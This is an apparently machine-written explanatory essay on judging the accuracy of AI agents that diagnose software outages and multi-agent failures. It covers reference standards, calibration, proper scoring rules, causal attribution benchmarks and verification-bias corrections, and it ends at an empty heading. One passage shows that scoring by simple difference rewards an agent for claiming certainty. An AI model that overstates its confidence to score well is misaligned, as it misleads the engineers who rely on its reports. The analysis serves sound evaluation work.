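# Evaluating AI diagnostic judgments when ground truth arrives late or never

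## Diagnostic verdicts and the ways confirmation fails

A diagnostic verdict is a judgment about why something has gone wrong. A doctor gives one when naming the disease behind a symptom, and an engineer gives one when tracing a website's failure to a faulty server. AI agents, which are language models that can run searches and operate software tools over many steps, now give such verdicts too, often with a probability attached. People usually evaluate verdicts by waiting to see how many turn out right. That requires somebody to learn the right answer, which for many verdicts comes months later, only for some cases, or never.

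Software outages show the difficulty. Suppose the checkout page of an online shop starts to fail at two in the morning. Monitoring software raises an alert, and an agent reads the logs, performance measurements and list of recent changes. Three minutes later it reports with 85 percent confidence that a release at 1:40 used up the database's connections. The engineer on call reverses the release, and the page recovers. The recovery is consistent with the agent's diagnosis, but also with other causes, because reversing a release usually means restarting the software, and a restart frees the connections whatever was holding them. By the end of the month the agent has handled several hundred such cases, and its owners want to know how many it diagnosed correctly.

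In *How We Know If Our Agent Is Right*, Alba admits that the company Mendral cannot give a single accuracy figure for the diagnostic agent it sells. The agent works on a related problem, diagnosing failures in continuous integration, the automatic building and testing of each code change. In 60 days it ran 36,564 investigations, with a median time of 134 seconds. Users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in only 70 of 35,305 completed sessions, about one in five hundred, and asked for a second look in 94. There was more data on whether programmers accepted the agent's proposed repairs, which they did in 68.3 percent of 628 cases. But when Mendral's staff read three rejected repairs from the customer with the worst record, the diagnosis was correct in all three. In one case, the team had made the same repair in a different file. Three cases from one customer cannot show how common this is, but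 they suggest that a rejected repair is weak evidence of a wrong diagnosis.

### Why the truth about an incident goes missing

The postmortem that engineers usually write after a serious incident, an account of what happened and why, may not be a reliable answer to grade the agent against. Resolve AI, which makes an incident agent, warns in *How do you evaluate an AI agent that investigates production systems?* that people frequently never establish what caused the alert and close the incident anyway, with part of the explanation "hand-waved". Asking the engineers directly does not help much. Willem Pienaar, co-founder of Cleric, another such company, recalled in MLOps Community's *Everything Hard About Building AI Agents Today* (2025) that engineers shown a proposed root cause often say it looks good but they are not sure it is real. In an earlier interview, MLOps Community's *Insights from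 Cleric*, Pienaar said that tests often supply the answer in writing software, but that diagnosis in live systems is mostly "an unsupervised problem", the machine-learning term for a task without labelled answers.

Vendors have a reason to emphasize the difficulty of confirming diagnoses. Resolve AI uses it to argue that customers should not try to build these evaluations themselves. Incident records also show this difficulty. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) reports an undetermined root cause for 29 percent of data-center network incidents, typically brief, isolated ones for which engineers reported only the symptoms. Public records are even less complete. In *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025), Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues examined the outage reports that large cloud operators published for 2020. They found no root cause for 122 of the Microsoft Azure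 and Google Cloud events, or 45.69 percent, while Amazon's cloud service gave a root cause for only 2.1 percent of its events. The outage-report figures reflect only what companies choose to publish, and their engineers may well know more.

Many incidents also end before anyone has explained them. At Huawei Cloud, the monitoring system marks an alert "automatically cleared" once the service returns to normal, according to *Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems* (2022). *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that, excluding false alarms, 19.7 percent of the severe incidents studied at Microsoft had recovered on their own, for instance through automatic retries. In another 22.4 percent, engineers relieved the symptom with an improvised fix. Google's outage agent also relies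 on the alert to decide when to stop. It works in a loop, attempting a remedy, waiting, and finishing if the alert has cleared, according to *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues). A cleared alert is good evidence that the symptom has gone but much weaker evidence of what caused it.

The evidence needed to check a diagnosis can also disappear. Telemetry, the logs and measurements that a running system emits, is stored for a limited time, and Barton describes its expiry as irreversible in *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents*. Barton works on the incident agent at Datadog, a monitoring company. The team's early test cases preserved only the signals close to the known cause, and the agent did better on them than in real investigations. When the team decided to keep more of the surrounding noise, they had to discard many of the old cases because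 the missing telemetry had expired. The number of cases fell by 35 percent and the pass rate by roughly 11 percent.

Researchers who need known causes leave out incidents without them. Yan and colleagues limited their detailed analysis to incidents with a full root cause analysis on file. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on 950 public incident reports, and excludes the many reports that announced a resolution but gave no cause or remedy. Both choices are sensible, but they leave out the incidents on which a verdict is hardest to check. If those incidents are also harder to diagnose, which seems likely, an agent will be more accurate on the published cases than in use.

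### Ground truth and reference standards

Ground truth is the fact that would make a verdict right or wrong, whether or not anyone ever learns it. The 1:40 release either exhausted the connections or did not, even if the logs are gone and engineers disagree about which of several contributing events to call the cause. A reference standard is the best available check used in place of ground truth, such as an autopsy, a biopsy or a panel of experts. The term comes from medicine, where researchers evaluate a test by comparing its results with those of a reference standard (*PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*). Confirmation is the arrival of a reference-standard result, even one that contradicts the verdict.

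The reference standards that agent builders tend to call "ground truth" contain errors, which the name makes easy to forget. Tran and colleagues use the causes that engineers wrote into public reports as their labels. Datadog's labels start from customers' feedback on an investigation, and the agent then helps to work out the true cause. Barton's team compared the results with human judgments and sends doubtful labels to human reviewers. Still, an agent that misdiagnoses a certain kind of failure could repeat the mistake while helping to write the label. Google sorts its labels into bronze (automatic rules), silver (programs whose confidence the engineers have calibrated against gold) and gold (verified by human experts). Papapanagiotou and colleagues accordingly distinguish "True Precision" from "Observed Precision". This is an improvement, but a gold label is still an expert's opinion based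 on whatever evidence survived.

A reference standard's shortcomings are easiest to see where a better standard exists. Researchers can score AI systems that check dental X-rays for apical periodontitis, inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root, against a human reading of the same image. The narrative review *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* cites a label that catches only 27 percent of the cases found by histopathology, the examination of tissue under a microscope. An AI system that always agreed with that label would get a perfect score while missing 73 of every 100 diseased teeth.

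### Four states of a verdict

What an evaluator can do about a missing answer depends on why it is missing, and it helps to sort verdicts into four states.

A verdict is *confirmed promptly* when the check takes minutes or hours. Mendral's agent once attributed 19 failing test files to a missing setting. Anyone could check this by adding the setting and rerunning the tests. Similarly, a doctor who suspects low blood sugar in a confused patient can check almost immediately with a finger-prick test.

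A verdict is *confirmed late* when the answer turns up in the ordinary course of events, but only after days or years. The same agent blamed a series of failed jobs on a broken code import, at 90 percent confidence, because the logs were full of import warnings. Eight days later an automatic re-investigation found that the warnings appeared exactly 52 times in every job, including the jobs that passed. The machines running the failed jobs had lost contact with the server, probably because they ran out of memory. In medicine, an emergency department might diagnose a harmless headache and send home a patient who later has a stroke. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (Khan, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that searches billing and insurance records for such pairs of early symptoms and later disease.

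Other verdicts are confirmed only if someone chooses to check. Suppose an agent attributes a slow server to a memory leak, and a restart fixes the slowness. Someone could still check the diagnosis by examining a saved copy of the server's memory. Similarly, a second clinician could review a diagnosis in a patient's chart, but Khan and colleagues note that chart review takes time and diagnostic skill, and that the standardized tools for it are still used mainly in research and academic settings.

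A verdict is *never confirmable* when no check remains. For example, a network fault clears after forty seconds, and the logs expire before anyone reads them. Or a doctor certifies a death as a heart attack, and the body is cremated without an autopsy. A diagnosis in either case is still right or wrong, but no one can now find out which.

Verdicts can move between these states, usually becoming harder to confirm. For example, once a clean-up program deletes the memory copy, no one can confirm the leak. In a database, a verdict whose answer is still coming looks the same as one whose answer will never arrive.

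### Measuring accuracy when the answers are known

Suppose an agent has handled 1,000 outages, blaming a recent software change in 300 of them and something else in the other 700. Engineers checked only some of these verdicts against a reference standard. If they knew the true cause of all 1,000, they could fill in the following table, where the letters stand for numbers of outages.

| | A recent change was the cause | Something else was the cause | Total |
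|---|---|---|---|
| Agent blamed a recent change | A | B | 300 |
| Agent blamed something else | C | D | 700 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the verdicts catch. Here it is the share of change-caused outages in which the agent blamed a change, or A/(A + C). Specificity is the share of non-cases that the verdicts correctly clear, D/(B + D). Predictive value is the share of verdicts of a given kind that are right: A/300 for verdicts that blame a change, D/700 for the others. (A verdict in the second row counts as right if no recent change was to blame, even when the agent named the wrong alternative.)

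The agent's log gives the 300 and the 700, but the rest of the table depends on what actually caused each outage. Estimating the predictive value of "a change did it" requires checking outages only among the 300. Estimating sensitivity also requires an estimate of C, the number of change-caused outages among the 700 that the agent attributed to something else, and engineers may have little reason to check those 700.

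Predictive value does not carry over from one setting to another. Suppose an agent has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. At a company where changes cause half of all outages, 89 percent of its verdicts blaming a change will be right. Where changes cause one outage in ten, only 47 percent of the same agent's verdicts blaming a change will be right.

### Calibration and scoring rules

When verdicts come with probabilities, their calibration can also be measured. Verdicts are well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often they turn out right, so about nine in ten verdicts given at 90 percent should be correct. Checking this requires confirmations, and substitutes such as user dismissals can mislead. Mendral's agent gave a confidence of 90 to 6,230 findings, of which users marked 41 percent as resolved and dismissed 42 percent. Most of these 2,594 dismissals must have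 had some reason other than the finding not being a real problem, because by Alba's own count users dismissed only 81 incidents for that reason in the whole period. Alba may be right that the agent is poorly calibrated, but the dismissal rate doesn't establish it.

A well-calibrated agent can also be useless. If changes cause a quarter of a company's outages, an agent that assigns every outage a 25 percent chance of having been caused by a change is perfectly calibrated but gives engineers no information about any particular outage. Scoring rules avoid this problem by grading each probability against its own outcome. If *p* is the stated probability that a verdict is right, and *y* is 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, the Brier score is (*p* − *y*)². The logarithmic score is −ln *p* for a right verdict and −ln(1 − *p*) for a wrong one. Both are losses, so lower is better. They differ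 most on confident mistakes. A wrong verdict stated with certainty gets a Brier score of 1 and an infinite logarithmic score.

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. If a forecaster believes a verdict has a 0.7 chance of being right and reports 0.7, its expected Brier loss is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it reports 1 instead, it loses nothing when the verdict is right and 1 when it is wrong, for an expected loss of 0.30. In general, the expected loss from reporting *p* is 0.21 + (*p* − 0.7)², which is smallest at 0.7. The absolute difference between *p* and *y* is an improper score, as the last column shows.

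| Reported probability, when the belief is 0.7 | Expected Brier loss | Expected logarithmic loss | Expected simple difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

A forecaster scored by the simple difference does best by claiming certainty, so a developer who trained or selected agents by that score would reward overconfidence.

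All of these scores require a value for *y*. Where people have not supplied one, developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another AI system's output. Tran and colleagues decided against using an LLM judge for root causes. Their reasons were that language models tend to give higher scores when they both predict and grade, that general-purpose models lack the specialist knowledge, and that the scores vary from run to run. Instead, they measured how closely each predicted cause resembled the engineers' text, though they concede that a close match can still name the wrong cause.

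## What makes a verdict about cause or fault correct

Every score in the previous section depends on whether a verdict is right. For a verdict such as "the patient's blood sugar is low," it is obvious which fact settles the matter. It is less obvious for "the 1:40 release took down the checkout page," which claims that the release caused the failure, not only that both happened. Such a claim is usually read as a counterfactual, meaning that the page would have kept working if engineers had held the release back and left everything else alone. No log records what would have happened, but this reading makes the claim definite enough to be true or false.

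This reading works well when only one change is suspected, but it can give two right answers when there are two. Suppose the release made each checkout hold its database connection for twice as long, and an hour earlier another team had halved the number of connections allowed. Neither change would have done any harm alone, and undoing either one would have kept the page up, so both are causes. An agent that names one of them is right, but a grader whose answer key lists only the other will mark it wrong.

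Suppose instead that the release would have used up the connections by itself, and that a security certificate expired at the same moment, which would also have stopped the checkout by itself. If only one of these events had happened, the checkout would still have failed. By the counterfactual test, then, neither event caused the outage, and no engineer would accept that conclusion in a postmortem.

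A different difficulty arises when a safeguard could have prevented the failure but didn't work. Suppose the shop's release software is supposed to halt any release that uses too many connections, but that night it was monitoring the wrong database. Either a sound release or a working check would have prevented the outage, so the test counts both the bad release and the failed check as causes. Engineers will still argue about which one to call *the* cause, and the test doesn't settle that question.

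### How agent benchmarks pick one step

Researchers who study the failures of AI agents have had to choose answers to these puzzles. In a task they call failure attribution, a model reads the log of a job that a team of language-model agents failed, then names the agent and the step responsible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a test set of 184 failure logs from 127 agent teams. Each log has one responsible agent and one decisive step.

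One definition of a decisive error uses a version of the counterfactual test. The test replaces a mistaken action in a failed run with a correct one, keeps the earlier steps as they were, and adjusts the later steps so that they are correct too. The mistake is a decisive error if the run would then succeed. If a run contains several decisive errors, only the earliest is labeled.

When a run contains two mistakes that would each have made it fail, the clause about later steps means that correcting the earlier one also removes the later one, so the earlier mistake counts as decisive. *ReCast* (2026) keeps the earliest-error rule but has the system itself continue from the corrected step. The system may then repeat the later mistake and fail again, in which case the log has no decisive error.

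In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a different rule for TraceElephant, their benchmark of 220 failed runs. They look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later should have caught it, they blame the verifier, because the agents could still have recovered until then. The table applies the rules to the three puzzles, assuming that nothing later could undo a mistake that was enough by itself to cause failure.

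| | Plain counterfactual test | Rule of Zhang and colleagues | Rule of Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mistakes, both needed for the failure | Both | The earlier | The later |
| Two mistakes, each enough alone | Neither | The earlier | The earlier |
| An early mistake that a later check should have caught | Both | The early mistake | The missed check |

A verdict that blames the agent who invented the fact is therefore right on one benchmark and wrong on the other, even if everyone agrees about what happened. The inevitability rule is also hard to apply. Taken literally, it requires every feasible continuation to fail, but a language model might notice its mistake in some continuation until almost the end of the run. The annotators cannot have read the rule that strictly, because they placed most of the decisive steps early in the run in two of the three systems.

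Agents also behave partly at random, so correcting a step may make success more likely without guaranteeing it. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore treats cause as a matter of degree. Its method resamples a step from the same model and measures how far the distribution of outcomes shifts. For steps that interact, it uses Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over every possible order of correcting the steps. Two mistakes split the blame equally, whether the failure required both or either alone was enough to cause it. This is better than blaming neither, but it hides a practical difference. Repairing either mistake would have saved the run in the first case, while the second required repairing both.

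Interactions between faults may be common. *VERSE* (2026) injected single faults into 297 successful runs, and 35.7 percent of the 3,868 injections made the run fail. Injecting two faults at once made the run fail 81.0 percent of the time. If the faults acted independently, the expected rate would be about 59 percent, but the pairs may have included more of the damaging kinds of fault.

### Cause and fault

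A verdict of fault adds a standard of proper conduct to a causal claim. Saying that a verifier should have caught an invented fact therefore requires a view about what the verifier's job was, as well as a counterfactual. An engineer who follows every rule may still cause an outage by shipping a release that breaks under a load nobody had reason to expect, but the engineer is not at fault. It is also possible to break the standard without causing harm, for example by skipping a mandatory review of a release that turns out to be harmless.

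Most mistakes in agent logs do not decide the outcome. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three annotators mark every mistake in 50 failed runs. They found 381, or more than seven per run, though each run had only one labelled decisive error. The agents later repaired 61.9 percent of the other 331 mistakes. Asking a model to "find the mistake" is therefore different from asking it what made the run fail. The cause may also lie outside the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises ruling out the grading software and the execution environment first, because a crashed test can make correct work look like a failure.

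Hospitals have been asking experts to find fault for much longer, and the results are not encouraging. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018) had a Dutch hospital committee review the records of 50 dead patients a second time without seeing its earlier conclusions. The committee looked for adverse events (harm caused by care or the lack of it) and then judged whether each was preventable.

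Klein and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When the committee reviewed 50 records twice, it reached the same judgment about whether an adverse event had occurred in 41 of them, or 82 percent. It found events in 25 records the first time and 28 the second, so chance alone would produce 50 percent agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.82 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On preventability, the committee reached the same judgment for 15 of 23 events, or 65 percent. Chance would produce 49 percent agreement, so kappa is only 0.32.

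Kappa for preventability was 0.64 when the same doctor reviewed and presented the case both times, and 0.03 when a different doctor did so the second time. This is weak evidence that each doctor applied a private standard fairly consistently, because each figure rests on about a dozen events and the confidence intervals overlap. Klein and colleagues suspect that the disagreement came from the lack of a clear definition. Their committee's working definition counted an event as preventable if certain measures could have prevented it, but left open which measures a hospital could reasonably have been expected to take.

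In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017) had four physicians rate each of 480 deaths from 0 to 100 for the probability that the patient would have survived to discharge with care that peers would accept as standard. This combines cause and fault in a single number, so when two reviewers differ, the rating does not show whether they disagree about the disease or the standard of care. The reliability of a single reviewer was 0.14.

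That figure is an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between cases. The rest comes from some reviewers being harsher than others and from noise. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016) found 0.27 in a British set of deaths and about 0.23 in an American one. Ratings on a five-point scale were no more reliable than percentages. In the British percentage ratings, differences in reviewers' overall harshness accounted for only 9 percent of the variation, so correcting for them would not have helped much. Another 64 percent was residual, which includes reviewers reacting differently to the same case.

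The physicians could have agreed about most deaths and still had an intraclass correlation of 0.14, because four-fifths of the ratings were exactly 0, which leaves little variation between cases to detect. They had trouble picking out the few deaths that better care might have prevented. Adding reviewers improves reliability slowly. If one reviewer has reliability *r*, the average of *k* reviewers has reliability *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), which is 0.39 for four reviewers at 0.14. (Kobewka and colleagues report 0.68 for their four, which does not follow from this formula.) Even a stable average shows only what reviewers typically think, and they may share a mistake.

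### Did single-answer labels make the models look bad?

The first results on Who&When were poor. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best method for finding the responsible agent was right 53.5 percent of the time, and the best method for finding the decisive step was right 14.2 percent. Labeling was also difficult for the three experts, who spent 84 hours on it and were unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their own first answers. They discussed those answers until everyone agreed.

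Chen and colleagues measured agreement before any discussion, using Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two raters. Alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. An alpha of 0.64 means that raters disagreed 36 percent as much as they would by chance. This is respectable, but trained people using the same definition still chose different steps on a fair number of logs.

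*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim et al., 2026) argues that many failures have no single decisive step. For its benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts read 289 logs and marked every step that they thought had helped to cause the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, 56.1 percent were marked by one expert, 27.8 percent by two and only 16.2 percent by all three. Pairs of experts differed in up to about 60 percent of cases. In the paper's example, two analysts disagree about proper conduct, with one faulting a team for writing code before searching the web and the other finding that order acceptable. The researchers deliberately gave the experts no common standard, so some of the disagreement must come from the study's design.

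MP-Bench also changes the scoring by comparing two rankings of the steps in a log. The first orders steps by how many experts marked them, and the second by the share of three readings in which the model blames them. The rankings are compared using a measure called nDCG. Each step on the model's list earns credit equal to the share of experts who marked it, divided by log₂(position + 1), and the total is then divided by the best total possible. Suppose all three experts marked step 1 and two of them marked step 3, and the model lists step 3 first and step 1 second. The model scores 0.91, whereas a grader who accepted only step 1 as the top answer would have given it zero.

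On this measure, counting the first five places, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.58 on logs from a hand-built agent team and 0.80 on logs from automatically assembled teams, compared with 0.24 and 0.42 for random rankings. In and colleagues attribute the earlier poor results to the assumption of a single answer rather than to "deficiencies in model capability."

Their experiment cannot support such a strong conclusion, because it changed the logs, the labels, the measure and the models at the same time. A better test would keep the single-answer labels and change only the model. Qi and colleagues nearly do this, using the original Who&When labels. In both studies below, the model read the whole log at once, without the right answer to the agents' task.

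| Decisive step named exactly, Who&When labels | Automatically assembled teams | Hand-built team |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, in Zhang and colleagues | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, in Qi and colleagues | 46.8% | 27.6% |

The newer model did several times better on the labels that had been blamed for models' low scores. Some of the gain could come from the labels having been public since 2025, but weak models were probably a large part of the original problem. Missing evidence also contributed. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the agents' outputs, as in Who&When, it found the decisive step in 16 percent of their logs. When they added the agents' inputs and a description of the system, it found the step in 28 percent. The labels still allowed only one answer per log.

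Qi and colleagues also built a set of 400 customer-service runs on which annotators agreed almost perfectly about the decisive step, with a kappa of 0.91. The best result on that set was only 52.8 percent, which suggests that ambiguous labels are not the main obstacle. The kappa may make the labels look more reliable than they are, since the annotators saw three models' suggestions before choosing. In a companion set of coding runs, the researchers dropped 24 of 110 because no two annotators had picked the same step. Single-answer labels surely lower models' scores on runs like those, but they do not explain most of the 2025 result.

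Researchers can avoid disputed labels by causing the failure themselves, inserting an error at a known step. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that inserted errors tend to leave cues in the text that reveal where they are. In one set of 311 runs, a simple classifier that used only the words of each step found the error every time, while GPT-4.1, given the whole log, found it in 58.8 percent of runs. Models trained on these labels scored almost 100 percent, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning text after the error. The models had learned to find the faulty step by where the agent's written reasoning stopped. On a benchmark that mixed inserted and natural failures, a similar classifier scored higher than GPT-4.1 on the inserted ones (65.7 percent to 48.1) but lower on the natural ones (20.0 percent to 54.5).

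### When the right answer is a paragraph

For outages, the reference standard is usually a written explanation, so graders need some way to compare two pieces of prose. CloudIR-Bench, by Tran and colleagues, scores predicted causes by their resemblance to the engineers' text, which can give a high score to an answer that doesn't identify the cause. On 18 July 2022, Google's customers could not attach files to support cases for five and a half hours. The engineers traced this to a configuration change in a load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers. A model answered that file upload had failed, "likely due to an issue with the backend service, API, or database". This answer scored high, although it restates the symptom and names no event that anyone could have undone to prevent the outage.

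Written root causes often have the form "A due to B", where A is the symptom and B is the cause. The incident summary that the model reads already contains A, so the model can match much of the reference text by repeating A, even if its guess for B is wrong.

Tran and colleagues checked 375 predicted root causes from three models by hand and found 26.4 percent correct. Only seven matched the reference precisely. On BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of words in context, the same three models averaged between 78 and 83 out of 100 on every company's incidents. Reading those scores as "about 80 percent right" would greatly overstate the models' accuracy. A grader would do better to ask whether undoing the event named in the verdict would have prevented the outage. Even then, a verdict that names a real cause missing from the published report will count as wrong.

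### What to score when experts disagree

Experts may disagree because some of them are mistaken or because the question has no single answer. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), which concerns errors in medical text, sends disputed labels to a further reviewer to find out whether annotators missed something, mislabelled it or hold different views. A similar check would work for diagnoses. Evaluators would give the experts the same evidence and the same definition of cause, show them each other's reasons, and ask again. If the experts now agree, the disagreement probably came from error or missing evidence. Chen and colleagues judge that at least 21 percent of the Who&When logs cannot be attributed reliably from outputs alone, and in one such log, restoring the inputs largely removed the ambiguity. If the experts still disagree, the question probably has no single answer. Evaluators should keep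 the first-round answers, because people also change their answers to match confident colleagues.

When annotators disagree because some of them made mistakes, the evaluator can score verdicts against a single agreed answer, perhaps allowing for small differences. In a pilot for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), annotators looked for the first false step in 18 pieces of model reasoning. Pairs of annotators agreed 86 percent of the time on whether there was an error, but only 43 percent of the time on the exact step. They were within one step of each other 64 percent of the time. Much of that disagreement is about where a mistake begins, so a verdict that is one step off deserves some credit.

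If several causes are real, as with the slow release and the halved connection limit, the evaluation should score the set of causes named, and it must penalize naming every candidate. On one benchmark, Xu and Gao found that naming every agent scored 49.2 percent on micro-F1, a measure that gives partial credit for overlap, while GPT-4.1 scored 50.0 percent. When only the exact set counted as correct, naming every agent scored 1.5 percent and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7 percent.

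When experts apply different standards of conduct, the best remedy is usually to state the standard in the question, for instance by asking which step broke a given rule. If the people who will use the verdicts hold different standards, a ranking like MP-Bench's is a sensible target because it shows which repairs most experts would make first. However, a step that every expert dislikes may not have affected the outcome.

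A probability distribution suits cases where one answer is true but the surviving evidence does not show which. Suppose two experts blame step 3 and a third blames step 7. With several candidates, the Brier score adds up the squared differences for each one. Averaged over the three experts' answers, the penalty is 0.44 for a verdict that gives step 3 two-thirds and step 7 one-third, and 0.67 for a verdict that gives step 3 all the probability. This gives the agent a reason to report its doubt. However, the score measures how well the agent predicts the experts, and two votes out of three do not mean there is a two-thirds chance that step 3 was the cause. If the origin cannot be isolated from the log, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends leaving the attribution unresolved and recording which observation is missing. An agent that does this should not score worse than one that guesses.

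## When the verdict decides which cases are checked

Even when a verdict has a definite right answer and a good check exists, engineers rarely check every verdict, and the content of a verdict often influences whether they check it. If an agent blames a recent change, engineers can rerun the release in a test system and see whether it fails, but if it blames something else, they may have no obvious place to start. Similarly, doctors can justify a biopsy more easily after a suspicious scan than after a clear one. An accuracy estimate based only on checked cases can then be wrong because those cases differ from the unchecked ones, an error called verification bias.

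In the earlier example, an agent handled 1,000 outages and attributed 300 to a recent change and 700 to something else. Suppose engineers check 240 of the 300 "change" verdicts and find 192 right, but check only 70 of the other 700 and find 63 right.

| | A recent change was the cause | Something else was the cause | Unchecked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent blamed a recent change | 192 | 48 | 60 | 300 |
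| Agent blamed something else | 7 | 63 | 630 | 700 |

Among the checked cases alone, sensitivity is 192/(192 + 7), or 96.5 percent, and specificity is 63/(63 + 48), or 56.8 percent. These figures suggest that the agent catches nearly every bad change but blames changes far too often. Both conclusions are probably wrong, because the engineers checked eight in ten of the "change" verdicts and only one in ten of the others.

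In medical research, the verdict often decides which cases are checked. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing* (Cortes, Hrabak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 49 studies of tests for thyroid lumps whose needle samples were inconclusive, and rated 31 at high risk of bias because of the way patients reached the reference standard. Only patients who had surgery got a definite diagnosis, from tissue examined under a microscope, and surgeons tend not to remove lumps that look harmless.

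### The Begg-Greenes correction

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983, which starts from the two predictive values. Of the checked "change" verdicts, 80 percent were right. If the 60 unchecked ones were right equally often, changes caused 240 of the 300 outages the agent blamed on them. Of the checked "something else" verdicts, 10 percent were wrong, so changes also caused about 70 of the 700 outages given that verdict. The agent therefore caught 240 of an estimated 310 outages caused by changes, a sensitivity of 77.4 percent. It correctly attributed 630 of the 690 other outages to something else, a specificity of 91.3 percent.

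In general, let *n*₁ be the number of "change" verdicts and *n*₀ the number of others. Let *PPV* and *NPV* be the shares of each that prove right when checked. Then:

sensitivity = *n*₁*PPV* / (*n*₁*PPV* + *n*₀(1 − *NPV*))

specificity = *n*₀*NPV* / (*n*₀*NPV* + *n*₁(1 − *PPV*))

This is Bayes' theorem, which here converts the chance of a cause given the verdict into the chance of the verdict given the cause.

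The predictive values need no correction, because each one uses a single row of the table. If engineers check 80 percent of a row without regard to whether the verdicts were right, they shrink both of its cells by the same proportion and leave the share of right verdicts unchanged. Sensitivity does need correction, because it compares cells in different rows, and the engineers checked those rows at different rates. Among checked cases, the agent caught about 27 changes for each one it missed. Dividing by eight, the ratio of the two checking rates, gives a corrected ratio of 3.4 to 1. Inverse-probability weighting gives the same answer by counting each checked case in the first row as 1.25 cases and each one in the second as 10.

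The corrected sensitivity depends heavily on the seven missed changes that engineers happened to find. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022) gives a formula for the confidence interval, which here runs from about 65 to 90 percent. Almost all of that width comes from the second row. Checking more "something else" verdicts would therefore improve the sensitivity estimate most, even though most of those checks will only confirm that the agent was right.

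### Engineers who check what they doubt

The correction assumes that the outcomes of unchecked cases are missing at random. This means that, among cases with the same recorded information, whether a case is checked does not depend on the truth. In the simple version above, only the verdict is recorded, so engineers can choose which "something else" verdicts to check however they like, as long as they are as likely to pick a wrong one as a right one.

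Real engineers probably do not choose that way. An engineer might read a verdict that blames a network fault, remember that a colleague released new code that evening, and decide to investigate. If such private doubts are better than chance, engineers will check a larger share of the wrong verdicts than of the right ones, and the 10 percent error rate among checked verdicts will be higher than the rate among the rest.

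The size of this effect depends on *k*, the ratio of the chance that engineers check a wrong verdict to the chance that they check a right one. Let *m* be the true number of missed changes among the 700. Engineers checked 7 of the *m* wrong verdicts and 63 of the 700 − *m* right ones, so 7/*m* = *k* × 63/(700 − *m*), which gives *m* = 700/(1 + 9*k*). The table keeps the estimate of 240 caught changes and varies only *k*.

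| Chance of checking a wrong "something else" verdict, compared with a right one | Missed changes | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Three times as high | 25 | 90.6% |
| The same (missing at random) | 70 | 77.4% |
| One-third as high | 175 | 57.8% |

The last row is also realistic. Engineers may check the outages with complete logs because those take less time, and the agent probably does better on them too. The counts in the original table fit all three rows equally well, so further analysis of them cannot determine *k*. Arifin and Yusof describe a method by the statistician Zhou that instead gives a range of answers for a plausible range of ratios.

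A better remedy is to have the engineers record whether they doubt each verdict before deciding whether to check it. Suppose they doubt 100 of the 700, check 50 of those and find 6 wrong. Of the 600 they do not doubt, they check 20 and find 1 wrong. Correcting each group separately gives 12 missed changes in the first and 30 in the second, for a sensitivity of 85.1 percent. The assumption is now easier to believe, since it concerns only the choice of checks among verdicts that engineers doubted equally. But the estimate is noisier, because the figure of 30 depends on a single wrong verdict. Choosing the checks at random would remove the need for the assumption.

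Arifin and Yusof apply several corrections to the records of 2,688 patients who had a heart scan for coronary artery disease. Doctors checked the result by angiography, an invasive X-ray of the arteries, in 30 percent of patients with a positive scan and 3.5 percent of those with a negative one.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed patients only | 97.5% | 14.4% |
| Begg-Greenes correction | 81.9% | 59.2% |
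| Model in which confirmation may depend on the disease | 71.2% | 64.4% |

The model in the last row does not assume that results are missing at random, but it can still be wrong about how a patient's chance of being checked depends on whether they have the disease. Its estimates imply that, among patients with a positive scan, doctors sent 21 percent of the diseased ones for angiography and 47 percent of the healthy ones. This is strange, because doctors who picked out the patients who looked sicker would have sent a larger share of the diseased ones.

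### How much the unchecked cases could matter

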